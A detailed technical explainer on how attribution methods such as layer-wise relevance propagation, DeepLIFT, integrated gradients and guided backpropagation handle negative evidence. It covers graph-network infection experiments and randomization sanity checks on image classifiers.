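If unit j is off, its activation is zero, so it passes on no relevance, and the gradient's mask blocks the signal at the same unit. Adding the shares from all active units above gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ·sⱼ, which is the backward signal at unit i. Relevance therefore equals activation times backward signal one layer further down, and eventually at the input. In the example network, the signals at the hidden units are −3 and +1 and the values are 1 and 4, so the relevances are −3 and +4. Max-pooling preserves this relation as long as the largest value receives all the relevance, just as it receives all the gradient.

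Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result for the ε rule with a negligible ε. For any activation function f, the rule computes the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of f at each unit. For ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is off. Tanh levels off, so its slope at z = 2 is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48, so the rule still passes relevance back through the unit.

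With a sigmoid, the ratio can become very large near z = 0, because the sigmoid's value there is about one half. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule did not give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that these large ratios were the reason.

For ReLU networks, then, the basic rule multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value and accounts for how much of the score comes from biases. The multiplication matters when a value is negative, as on the cold day in the frost example, where the gradient is negative but the relevance is positive.

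In a linear model, the relevance also equals the drop in the score when the feature is set to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats this drop, called the leave-one-out score, as the benchmark that LRP should approximate. In a nonlinear network, the two can differ even in sign. At x = 3, the example network's score is 2 and its gradient is −1, so the basic rule assigns −3 to x and +5 to the active unit's bias. But setting x to 0 lowers the score from 2 to −1, so the leave-one-out score is +3.

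The two numbers agreed at x = 1 only because both hidden units stay active from 0 to 1. The first unit switches off between 0 and 3, and the local slope at 3 does not reflect that. For the same reason, the relevance of x jumps from +3.98 at x = 1.99 to −2.01 at x = 2.01, while the score barely changes.

### Features with a value of zero

As with the frames in the geoscience study, the ε, αβ and z+ rules all give zero relevance to a feature with the value 0, however large its gradient. This happens because the rules multiply by the input, not because of clipping. Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the input, so it doesn't miss features for this reason.

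Suppose a model scores the risk of infection as y = 2 − 3m, where m is 1 for an immune person and 0 for someone at risk. A person at risk scores 2. The basic rule assigns all of this score to the bias and none to m, although the score is high because the person lacks immunity.

Now let u be +1 for an immune person and −1 for someone at risk. The model y = 0.5 − 1.5u gives each person the same score as before. For someone at risk, u has a relevance of (−1.5)·(−1) = +1.5, and the bias contributes the other 0.5. For an immune person, the score is −1 under either coding, but the relevance of the immunity feature changes from −3 to −1.5.

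Changing the coding changes the implicit point of comparison. With 0 and 1, the comparison is with a person at risk. With −1 and +1, it is with a value halfway between the two groups, which no actual person has. Neither coding is uniquely correct, but the second gives both groups nonzero relevance.

Bach and colleagues coded images of handwritten digits the same way, with −1 for white pixels and +1 for black ones, so that blank areas could also count as evidence. In a handwritten 4, the basic rule gave the blank area at the top strong positive relevance for the score for "4". The same area had negative relevance for the score for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

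They tested the relevance scores by flipping pixels from black to white or the reverse. Flipping the blank pixels with the highest relevance quickly lowered the prediction for the correct digit and turned many 3s into 8s. They also explained the score for "8" on images of a 3 and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance first. After some of the flips, the network classified the images as 8s. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero had much less effect. The negative values therefore identified evidence against a class, at least in this network. Because the network used ReLUs and the relevance scores came from the basic LRP rule, the test supports signed gradient times input as much as it supports LRP.

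### Measuring from an explicit reference

LRP implicitly uses a reference of zero, and in a ReLU network its basic rule uses only the slope at the input. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients let the user choose the reference, and they also account for how the output changes between the reference and the input.

DeepLIFT, the method from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the reference and the input and records how much each unit changes. It then works backward with multipliers, which play the role of gradients. The multiplier of a connection is its weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. To score a feature, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each path, adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the change in the feature. It assigns nothing to biases, because they are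 the same in both runs.

In the example network, the first hidden unit falls from 2 to 1 and the second from 5 to 4 when the input changes from the reference value 0 to 1. Both units are active in both runs, so each ReLU has a multiplier of 1. The path through the first unit gives (−3)·1·(−1) = +3, and the path through the second gives 1·1·(−1) = −1. The total is +2, which equals the change in the score from −1 to 1.

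With the same reference, DeepLIFT also gets the sign right at x = 3. The first unit's input falls from 2 to −1, a change of −3, and its output falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2, so its ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3. The paths give (−3)·(2/3)·(−1) = +2 and −1, which sum to +1. Multiplying by the change of 3 in x gives +3, whereas the basic rule gave −3.

Integrated gradients, the averaging method from the opening section, gives the same values. From 0 to 1, the gradient is +2 throughout, so x receives 1·2 = +2. From 0 to 3, the gradient is +2 for the first two thirds of the line and −1 for the last third, which averages to +1, so x receives 3·1 = +3. The two methods must agree here because there is only one feature and each method's attributions add up to the change in the score. With several features, they can divide the change differently. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation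 between the two methods in their tests, except in networks that multiply features together.

DeepLIFT can also track positive and negative contributions separately, but one kind can still become the other as they pass down through the layers. As Sixt and colleagues write the rule for a linear layer, the positive part below the layer combines the positive part above, passed through positive weights, with the negative part above, passed through negative weights. In the example network, the −3 at the first unit is multiplied by the weight of −1 and becomes +3. Guided backpropagation discards this negative-times-negative term. According to Sixt and colleagues, this mixing is why DeepLIFT still depends on a network's last layers, unlike most of the other methods they tested.

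Treating positive and negative contributions separately matters most when they cancel inside a unit. In the network min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), with i₁ = 3, i₂ = 1 and a reference of zero for both, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to i₂. Yet the output would be 0 if i₁ were 0, so it depends on both inputs.

DeepLIFT's other rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, averages the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones, and vice versa. The +3 from i₁ raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added after the −1, an average of 2.5. The −1 from i₂ changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output by 1 if it is added second, an average of −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so i₁ receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ receives +0.5.

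Shrikumar and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. They generated artificial DNA sequences and inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. The network had one output for whether both patterns were present and one for each pattern separately. In sequences with both patterns, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave the TAL1 pattern a zero or negative total score for the "both" output. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

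Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never missed TAL1 in this way, but it also gave TAL1 positive importance for the output that indicated only GATA1. A method that discards negative signals can therefore look reliable on a test that counts only missed evidence.

### Negative relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need extra LRP rules because they contain more than linear layers and simple activations. At each position in a text, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each position. A softmax computes the weights from numbers called logits. Recent methods differ in whether relevance passes only through the values or also through the attention weights.

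You and colleagues compare two such methods. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance through the values alone. A value can still receive negative relevance if it works against the average. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, and then carries the first half back through the softmax. If Zᵢ is the logit for position i, Aᵢ its attention weight and R the relevance, the softmax rule is

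R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ·(R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ·Σₖ R(Aₖ)).

The subtraction can produce negative relevance even when every attention weight has zero or positive relevance. For example, if two positions each have a logit of 1, their attention weights are both 0.5. If those weights have relevances of 1 and 0, the logits receive relevances of +0.5 and −0.5. The negative value makes sense because the weights must add up to one. A higher logit for the second position would therefore take attention away from the first, an effect that CP-LRP leaves out.

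Propagating relevance through the softmax does not always improve the explanation. AttnLRP, which does this, does better than CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, on tests that insert or delete features in order of relevance. But when You and colleagues explained a BERT language model trained to classify movie reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with the leave-one-out scores. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule relies on a local approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a feature. The rule also multiplies by the logit, so a logit of exactly 0 gets no relevance, however much changing it would shift the attention.

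Later processing can remove or reverse signs that the propagation rule kept. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of the ε rule to forecasting models, then averages the absolute relevance over many examples. This suits its aim of measuring how strongly one variable affects another, but the average no longer shows whether that effect is positive or negative.

*LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients to individual transformer layers and divides the contributions by their total, so they add up to 1. If the total is negative, the division reverses every sign. For example, contributions of +1 and −3 become −0.5 and +1.5.

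## The infection experiment on graph networks

Baldassarre and Azizpour tested sensitivity analysis (SA), guided backpropagation (GBP) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on graph networks, which take a graph as input instead of an image or a table. The networks predicted how a disease spreads through a small artificial population. Baldassarre and Azizpour had set the rules of the task, so they could compare each explanation with the actual reason for a person's state. As far as they knew, no earlier work had focused on explaining graph networks.

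### The task and the network

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In the infection task, each node is a person and each edge is a one-way relationship. Some relationships are virtual and cannot transmit the disease. A sick person infects everyone they have a non-virtual edge to, except those who are immune. The network has to predict who is sick after one step.

The only informative features are whether a person is sick, whether a person is immune, and whether an edge is virtual, each encoded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each person also has two features that are random numbers, and each edge has one. The network should learn to ignore these random features, and a good explanation should give them no importance.

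The training set contained 100,000 random graphs with up to 30 nodes, and the validation and test graphs had up to 60. The settings published with the code allow at most 10% of the people in a training graph to be sick, which works out to no more than two, but allow up to 40% in a validation graph.

A graph network keeps a list of numbers for every node and edge, and updates these lists in layers. The infection network first updates each edge by combining its numbers with those of the person it comes from. It then updates each person by pooling the numbers from all incoming edges, either by adding them (sum pooling) or by keeping only the largest (max pooling), and combining the result with the person's own numbers. The same weights apply across the whole graph, so the network can handle graphs of any size.

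The infection network has one such layer. Before it, the network converts the features of each person and edge into hidden units. After it, a weighted sum of each person's hidden units gives that person's score, and a positive score means "infected". A person's own features pass through two ReLUs on the way to that person's score, while the features of a neighbour or an edge pass through three. GBP can delete a negative signal at any of these ReLUs.

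### Explanations for individual people

For their detailed comparison, Baldassarre and Azizpour kept the signs of SA's gradients instead of squaring them. They explained the score for "infected" even for people who stayed healthy. The table below describes four people from graphs on which a network with max pooling made the correct prediction.

| Person | Prediction | SA | GBP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
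| Immune, surrounded by sick people | healthy | marks immunity | omits immunity | marks immunity |
| Immune, with a sick neighbour | healthy | negative for immunity | highlights the sick neighbour | mostly negative for the person's own features, slightly positive for neighbours |
| At risk, with a virtual edge from a sick neighbour | healthy | negative for the virtual edge and own immunity, positive for own sickness | positive for own sickness only | negative for own health, a healthy neighbour and the virtual edge, positive for the sick neighbour |
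| At risk, with a non-virtual edge from a sick neighbour | infected | positive for the neighbour's sickness, negative for "virtual" | only the positive part of SA's result | positive for the neighbour's sickness and for the edge not being virtual |

The first person is the case from the opening section, in which GBP omits the immunity that keeps the person healthy.

For the second person, the GBP map could mislead a reader more than a blank map would. It highlights the sick neighbour, who does raise the network's score for "infected". But the network predicted "healthy", and a reader who wants to know why would see only the main evidence against that prediction.

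The third person's case shows that the problem also affects edges. The sick neighbour cannot infect this person because their relationship is virtual. GBP omits the edge and highlights the person's own "sick" feature, but this only indicates that the score would be higher if the person had been sick from the start.

In these three cases, the missing feature lowers the score. A non-virtual edge raises it, because the "virtual" feature has the value −1 and a negative gradient. In another example, a person catches the disease from a neighbour over a non-virtual edge. GBP correctly identified the neighbour but gave the edge very little importance. LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and the edge, and negative relevance to the person's initial health. SA, here in its squared form, put most of the importance on the person's own node.

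In these examples, GBP therefore omitted or nearly omitted features the network relied on. The example network shows that GBP can also give a feature a score with the wrong sign, but Baldassarre and Azizpour describe no case of this in a trained graph network.

### The same rule in two different networks

Learning the correct rule does not determine whether GBP will omit immunity. Consider a person who is not sick at the start. Let m be +1 if the person is immune and −1 if not, and let e be 1 if a sick neighbour has a non-virtual edge to the person and 0 otherwise. Both of these networks predict the outcome correctly:

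y = 2e − 3·ReLU(m) − 1

y = 2e + 1.5·ReLU(2 − m) − 5.5

They even give the same score in all four possible situations:

| | Exposed (e = 1) | Not exposed (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (m = −1) | +1 | −1 |
| Immune (m = +1) | −2 | −4 |

For an immune person who is exposed, the gradient for m is −3 in the first network and −1.5 in the second. GBP gives m a score of 0 in the first network because it clips the signal of −3 at ReLU(m). In the second network, the signal is +1.5, so GBP lets it through, and the first-layer weight of −1 turns it into the correct score of −1.5.

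The trained network probably resembled the first of these. Another training run could have produced a network closer to the second, and GBP would then have marked immunity as evidence against infection. The published settings include a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero. This makes omissions more likely, because once GBP has clipped a feature's main connection, few others remain to carry its signal.

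### What the published code does

The code that Baldassarre and Azizpour released clips negative signals to zero at the output of every operation, including weighted sums, additions and pooling, while standard GBP does so only at ReLUs. For the score "infected", the extra clipping makes no difference in this network, because signals only become negative when the backward pass multiplies them by weights, and standard GBP would clip the same signals at the next ReLU. The scores of the input features can still be negative, as in standard GBP.

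The additional clipping does matter when explaining "healthy" by reversing the score, because the backward pass then starts with −1. If the last weighted sum also uses the modified code, clipping removes this signal and every feature gets zero. Standard GBP would first multiply the −1 by the last layer's weights. In the first of the two small networks, the signal at ReLU(m) would become +3, and immunity would receive the same score. In the second, the signal would become −1.5, and GBP would omit immunity. So explaining the predicted class can help, but not reliably.

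The code also shows that the experiment's LRP rule included contributions of both signs, unlike the formula printed in the paper, and used ε = 10⁻¹⁶.

With such a small ε, LRP in a ReLU network is the gradient times the feature's value. Every informative feature in the infection task is +1 or −1, so its relevance has the same size as the gradient and differs in sign only where the feature is −1. A healthy person has −1 for "sick", for example, so a gradient of +2 on that feature becomes a relevance of −2.

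For the informative features in this task, LRP added only a change of sign to the signed gradient, so multiplying SA's gradients by the feature values would have given the same explanations. This affects how to read Baldassarre and Azizpour's finding that LRP's explanations were more natural than SA's, and their suggestion that dividing up the output suits categorical features. GBP differs from both methods in a more basic way, because multiplying its scores by the feature values could not restore what clipping removed.

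### Causes that all three methods miss

Max pooling, rather than clipping, causes some omissions in graph networks. In one of the small graphs, a healthy person had two sick neighbours, and the network used max pooling. All three methods identified only one neighbour as the source of infection, because the backward pass through max pooling follows only the largest value.

Suppose the neighbours send the values 1.00 and 0.98. The pooled value is 1.00, and the neighbour that sent 1.00 gets all the credit. Yet removing that neighbour would lower the pooled value by only 0.02, to the other neighbour's 0.98. Only removing both would show how much the network relies on them. A public health worker who trusted the explanation would trace one contact and miss the other.

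With sum pooling, the explanations for the same graph included both sick neighbours. But sum pooling sometimes made the predictions worse. When an immune person was surrounded by sick people, the network with sum pooling was wrong, while the one with max pooling was correct. Baldassarre and Azizpour explain that many small contributions can add up over a large neighbourhood. The training data may have made this error more likely, because each training graph had at most two sick people, so the network would never have seen an immune person with three sick neighbours.

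One could also keep max pooling and change only the explanation. One proposal for LRP replaces the maximum with a smoother function, the Lp norm, which gives every neighbour some credit, but many unimportant neighbours can then together receive a large share. For example, with p = 2 the credit is proportional to the square of each value, so if two neighbours send 1 and eight send 0.5, the eight weaker ones receive half the credit.

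Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for the neighbours that would have led to a similar prediction if they had been the maximum, and dividing the credit among them. They illustrate the idea with a diagram but do not report a test of it.

Attributions also leave out edges that have no features. Such an edge can be essential, since the disease could not spread without it, but it has no input number to receive a score. The paper proposes adding up the relevance at the network's intermediate steps, where information passes along each edge.

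### Predicting solubility

In their second task, Baldassarre and Azizpour trained networks to predict the logarithm of an organic molecule's solubility in water, measured in moles per litre. The dataset contained about 1,000 molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Networks with three to five graph layers performed comparably to those in earlier work.

The solubility task was explained only with LRP, so it provides no evidence about GBP. This is unfortunate, because a molecule's solubility depends on groups of atoms that lower it as well as groups that raise it. LRP gave positive relevance to the OH groups on the outside of molecules and negative relevance to carbon rings and to the long hydrocarbon chain in 4-hexylresorcinol, which agrees with what chemists know.

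Agreement with chemistry is limited evidence, because the network could have learned something else that correlates with the same groups. Baldassarre and Azizpour therefore altered one molecule step by step, following LRP's ranking. They turned single bonds between carbon and oxygen into double bonds, then removed oxygen atoms, and the predicted solubility fell. They chose the changes by hand because deleting an atom automatically often leaves an impossible molecule. They reported no comparison with other changes, such as removing atoms that LRP had ranked as unimportant.

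The way atoms are encoded limits what these explanations can show. In the released code, each atom has 47 features, and 44 of them encode the element as a single 1 among zeros. LRP gives no relevance to features that are zero, so an oxygen atom can receive relevance for being oxygen, but a carbon atom cannot receive negative relevance for not being oxygen.

### How much the experiment establishes

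The infection experiment shows that GBP can omit a decisive feature in a trained network, but not how often this happens. Baldassarre and Azizpour illustrated about ten predictions, several from the same few graphs. They did not calculate a score for any of the three methods.

The known rule would have made such a score possible. For every immune person with a non-virtual edge from a sick neighbour, one could check whether the "immune" feature received a nonzero attribution. Doing this for all the validation graphs and several training runs would give an omission rate and show how much it depends on the network's weights. One could also measure how much importance each method gave the random features.

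They also judged for themselves which explanations were natural, based on how a person would describe the infection in terms of cause and effect. This favours statements about the features' actual values, such as "the neighbour is sick", over statements like "the score would rise if this person were more sick". But the second kind may be more useful to someone who wants to know what would change the prediction.

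The network may also have learned something other than the known rule for the data. When everyone in a graph was healthy, the gradient-based explanations for the sum-pooling network indicated that a person would be more likely to become infected if their neighbours were less immune. Under the rule, a neighbour's immunity has no effect on whether that neighbour infects others. However, the program that generated the graphs never made a person both sick and immune, so an immune neighbour was always healthy. The network could have learned to use this pattern, in which case the explanations would be correct for the network even though they contradict the rule.

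### Later benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have since built graph benchmarks that score explanations numerically. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out that determining the correct attributions for images and text requires human judgment, which is expensive and unreliable. They used graph tasks for which a program can compute the correct attributions, and released their data and code. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, objected that it considered only which features mattered, when explaining a graph network also involves finding the relevant part of the graph.

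*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes a newer infection benchmark that tests longer chains of transmission. A few people in a random graph are infected, and the correct explanation for another person is the path from an infected person to them. The paper scores each method by how well its attributions separate the edges on this path from all other edges. It mainly compares methods based on attention weights, with random attributions as a baseline.

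This benchmark cannot detect the omission that Baldassarre and Azizpour observed. Its correct answers contain only the path that transmits the disease, so they include no evidence that a person should stay healthy. A method that discards all negative evidence could still get a perfect score.

Planted answers can mislead in other ways as well. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several problems that Faber and colleagues identified in 2021, and most of them apply to the original infection task:

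- A network can predict one class by default, through its bias, and look only for evidence of the other. In the first small network above, an unexposed person who is at risk gets a score of −1 from the bias alone, so no feature explains why that person is healthy.
- The evidence can be redundant. If either of two sick neighbours would be enough, an explanation that names only one may accurately describe what the network used.
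- A trivial method can score well. When infection spreads only one step, simply highlighting a person's direct neighbours will often include the right answer.

A planted pattern may also be larger than what the network needs. One common benchmark attaches house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a square or a triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that marks only the triangle would lose points for omitting the other edges, even if the network did not rely on them.

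Average scores can hide poor individual explanations. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also used an infection dataset, and chose for each network the explanation method that agreed best with the correct answers overall. Even so, the explanation shown for a randomly chosen person had little visible agreement with the actual path of infection. The paper recommends caution in interpreting a model from single explanations. The same caution applies to the ten or so examples from 2019.

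The quality of an explanation depends on the network as well as the method. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used gradients to rank the edges in graphs without planted answers. It then tested whether the top 10% mattered more to the prediction than randomly chosen edges. On a scale where zero means no better than random, three graph models averaged between 24 and 31, and all the others averaged 14 or less. The study tested only gradients, so it does not show whether clipping would have improved or worsened the results.

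In the Negative Evidence benchmark, some edges count against the predicted class. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) used it to compare signed gradients for each edge with GNNExplainer, a popular method that searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. The signed gradients recovered the correct answer, but GNNExplainer gave the negative edges a score of zero, the same as irrelevant ones. This result is the closest parallel to GBP's omission, although GNNExplainer does not clip at ReLUs.

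With two classes, GNNExplainer kept the negative edges and dropped the positive ones when it explained the opposite class, so running it once for each class recovers both kinds of evidence. This is less reliable with more than two classes, a case the paper also tested, because a network can learn the evidence for each class separately from the evidence against the others. An edge that counts against one class may therefore not count in favour of another.

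## What clipping does in image classifiers

In the infection network, clipping could erase a feature because few hidden units carried its signal. A pixel in an image classifier affects the score through many more paths. The first layer of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer classifier, applies 64 filters of 3×3 pixels, so each pixel away from the border feeds 9·64 = 576 first-layer units. Clipping is unlikely to block every path, and most pixels on an object receive some nonzero attribution. However, these attributions depend mainly on the image and hardly at all on the class that guided backpropagation (GBP) is supposed to explain.

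### Why the map resembles the image

Nie and colleagues proved this for a small random-weight network with one convolutional hidden layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that computes one score per class. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. If the hidden layer has enough filters, GBP returns approximately a scaled copy of the input image, whichever class it is used to explain.

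The proof starts from the formula in which GBP adds up first-layer weight vectors with non-negative coefficients. Let y be one patch of the image, meaning the pixels that a filter covers at one position. The backward signal at filter i is simply its output weight vᵢ, so the patch receives the sum of

max(vᵢ, 0)·wᵢ

over the active filters. With many filters, this sum is close to the number of filters times the average term, and the average has two factors:

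- The output weights average 0 before clipping. Clipping replaces the negative ones by 0, which raises the average to c/√(2π), or about 0.4c.
- A filter is active only if wᵢ·y is positive, so the active filters all point to the same side as the patch. In every other direction they vary randomly and cancel out. Counting inactive filters as zero, their average is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, a vector in the direction of the patch itself.

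The two factors are independent, so the average term is the product of their averages, c²/(2π)·y/‖y‖. If the patches have similar lengths, putting them back in their places gives a scaled copy of the image. The class affects the result only through the output weights, which have the same average for every class after clipping.

Without clipping, the output weights average 0 and so does the product, which leaves only random fluctuations. The same paper proves that the gradient map of such a network is approximately noise. The deconvolutional network also gives noise, because it clips the signals but does not exclude inactive filters, and the average over all filters is 0. Recovering the image therefore takes both of GBP's masks, unless the network has max-pooling. The largest value in a neighbourhood usually belongs to an active unit, so max-pooling can substitute for the mask that excludes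 inactive filters, and the deconvolutional network then reproduces the image too.

The number of filters needed depends mostly on the filter's size. For a 3×3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Depth makes little difference, because in a deep random network the signals that arrive at the first hidden layer are again approximately Gaussian with mean 0, and the last clipping step gives them a positive average.

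### What this does to the sign

If the map is a scaled copy of the image, each pixel's attribution has the same sign as the pixel's value. Classifiers usually subtract an average from the image first, so a negative value means "darker than average". GBP would then give dark pixels negative scores and bright pixels positive ones for every class, regardless of how those pixels affect the class's score.

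A network with a single pixel x shows how this happens. Its four hidden units are ReLU(x), ReLU(2x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−2x). The score for class A weights them by 1, −3, 2 and −3, and the score for class B weights them by −3, 1, −4 and 1.

| | Class A, x = 1 | Class B, x = 1 | Class A, x = −1 | Class B, x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −5 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| GBP | +1 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

At x = 1 only the first two units are active, and both have positive weights from x, so GBP cannot be negative for any class. At x = −1 only the other two are active, and GBP cannot be positive. I chose the output weights to make GBP wrong in all four cases, but GBP is not much better on a wide random network. The network's gradient at any pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, while the image determines GBP's sign, so the two signs agree for about half the pixels.

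A related result, which also holds for trained networks, is that the sum of each pixel's GBP score times its value is never negative, whatever the class, if the first layer has no biases. Each active first-layer unit then has a positive weighted input, and GBP combines these units with non-negative coefficients. If the whole network has no biases, the same sum computed with the gradient equals the class's score, which can be negative. For example, class A has a score of −5 at x = 1, while GBP times input is +1. Multiplying GBP by the input therefore does not give a pixel's contribution to the class's score. Where GBP is proportional to x, the product is proportional to x², so every pixel seems to support every class.

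### From random to trained networks

Trained weights are not random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that GBP recovers part of the image when the network is trained. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and fade from the map. Higher layers filter out more of the background. They also plotted the incoming weights of two randomly picked units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly identical distributions. From this they inferred that GBP gives almost the same map for every unit in that layer. A class's map would then be a non-negative mixture of nearly identical maps, so changing the mixing proportions would hardly affect it.

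Two histograms are weak evidence for a claim about thousands of units, but the paper also reports tests of the claim's consequences. One test examined the role of small filters. For a photograph of a tabby cat, GBP produced a recognisable map from a random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, but noise from a random network with 4,096 fully connected hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the photograph, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional one with 64 filters.

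For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues then picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for GBP, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the GBP map stayed almost the same even though the prediction had changed.

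GBP maps depend on some of what a network has learned. When Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights layer by layer from the input upward and left the rest random, the maps lost more background with each additional stage of convolutional layers. Loading the fully connected layers made almost no further difference. In the fully trained network, randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a late one had little visible effect. So the map can show which patches get through the convolutional layers, but all the classes share those layers.

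### Restoring the negative signals

GBP and the gradient differ only in clipping, so comparing them isolates its effect. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) made this comparison on VGG-16 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, along with similar ones for RectGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each photograph, they computed one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring, then correlated the edge patterns in the two maps.

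They also used a pointing game on photographs that contain several kinds of object. A method scores a hit if the highest value in its map for a class falls on an object of that class. In a restricted version, the map for the top-scoring class is used for every class. A method whose maps depend on the class should do worse in the restricted version.

| Method | Correlation, highest and lowest class | Pointing game | Restricted game |
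|---|---|---|---|
| GBP | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| RectGrad, large negative products kept | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |

In all three pairs, keeping the negative terms makes the maps differ more between classes. GBP loses 1.2 percentage points in the restricted game, compared with 7.6 for the gradient. But a difference between maps does not prove that either map is right. Khakzar and colleagues noticed that the gradient maps for different objects still looked alike in many photographs, but did not explain why.

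Discarding signs causes similar trouble in other methods. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, then adds the weighted maps together. The resulting maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes had a correlation of only 0.03. When Khakzar and colleagues made the terms positive before adding them, the correlation rose to 0.69.

### Randomization tests

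An explanation of a trained network should also change if the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this requirement.

The first test replaced learned weights with random ones. The cascading version started at the layer nearest the score and worked down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception V3 trained on ImageNet. After each step, the experimenters compared the new map with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, both with signs and using absolute values, and for ImageNet also by edge patterns and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps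 of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the GBP maps did not change, however much of the network they randomized. In another example, GBP maps of a child's skeletal X-ray were practically indistinguishable between a network trained to estimate bone age and one with random weights.

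The claim that GBP maps do not change at all is too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf got different maps when they repeated the test, and they confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. Their maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer. This fits the experiments on partly trained networks, in which the early convolutional layers affected the map and the fully connected layers did not.

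In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its GBP maps differed visibly from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, so someone who saw only these maps could take them for sensible explanations.

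After randomization, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked like the originals, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the object survives even when the gradient is meaningless.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and found that GBP's maps were among the most similar to it. But an edge-like map does not prove that clipping is at fault. They analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter, then ReLUs, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active, and this pattern changes at edges. Every hidden unit in this network has a backward signal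 of +1, so GBP clips nothing and equals the gradient.

### How the z+ rule loses the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to other methods that modify the backward pass and found that most fail. They proved why LRP's z+ rule, which keeps only positive contributions, fails.

The rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 after one layer, 0.56 and 0.44 after two, and 0.502 and 0.498 after five. If it all starts at the second unit, the shares after five layers are 0.498 and 0.502. The shares now barely depend on the starting unit, although only the starting unit distinguished one class from another.

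The same happens in general because a matrix without negative entries can only mix its columns in positive proportions. The possible results form a cone that narrows with each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector to a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem excludes some cases, such as limits with two orthogonal columns. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, and with 1×1 filters it happens only within each image position.

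Once the product has converged, the later layers can only rescale the map or reverse its sign. Rescaling is invisible because heatmaps are normalized before display. Sign changes did occur, because the starting relevance is the score itself. If randomizing the last layer makes a positive score negative, the whole map changes sign but keeps its pattern. Sixt and colleagues allowed for this by also comparing the original map with the inverted one. A blue object in such a heatmap means only that the explained score was negative and does not show which pixels lowered it.

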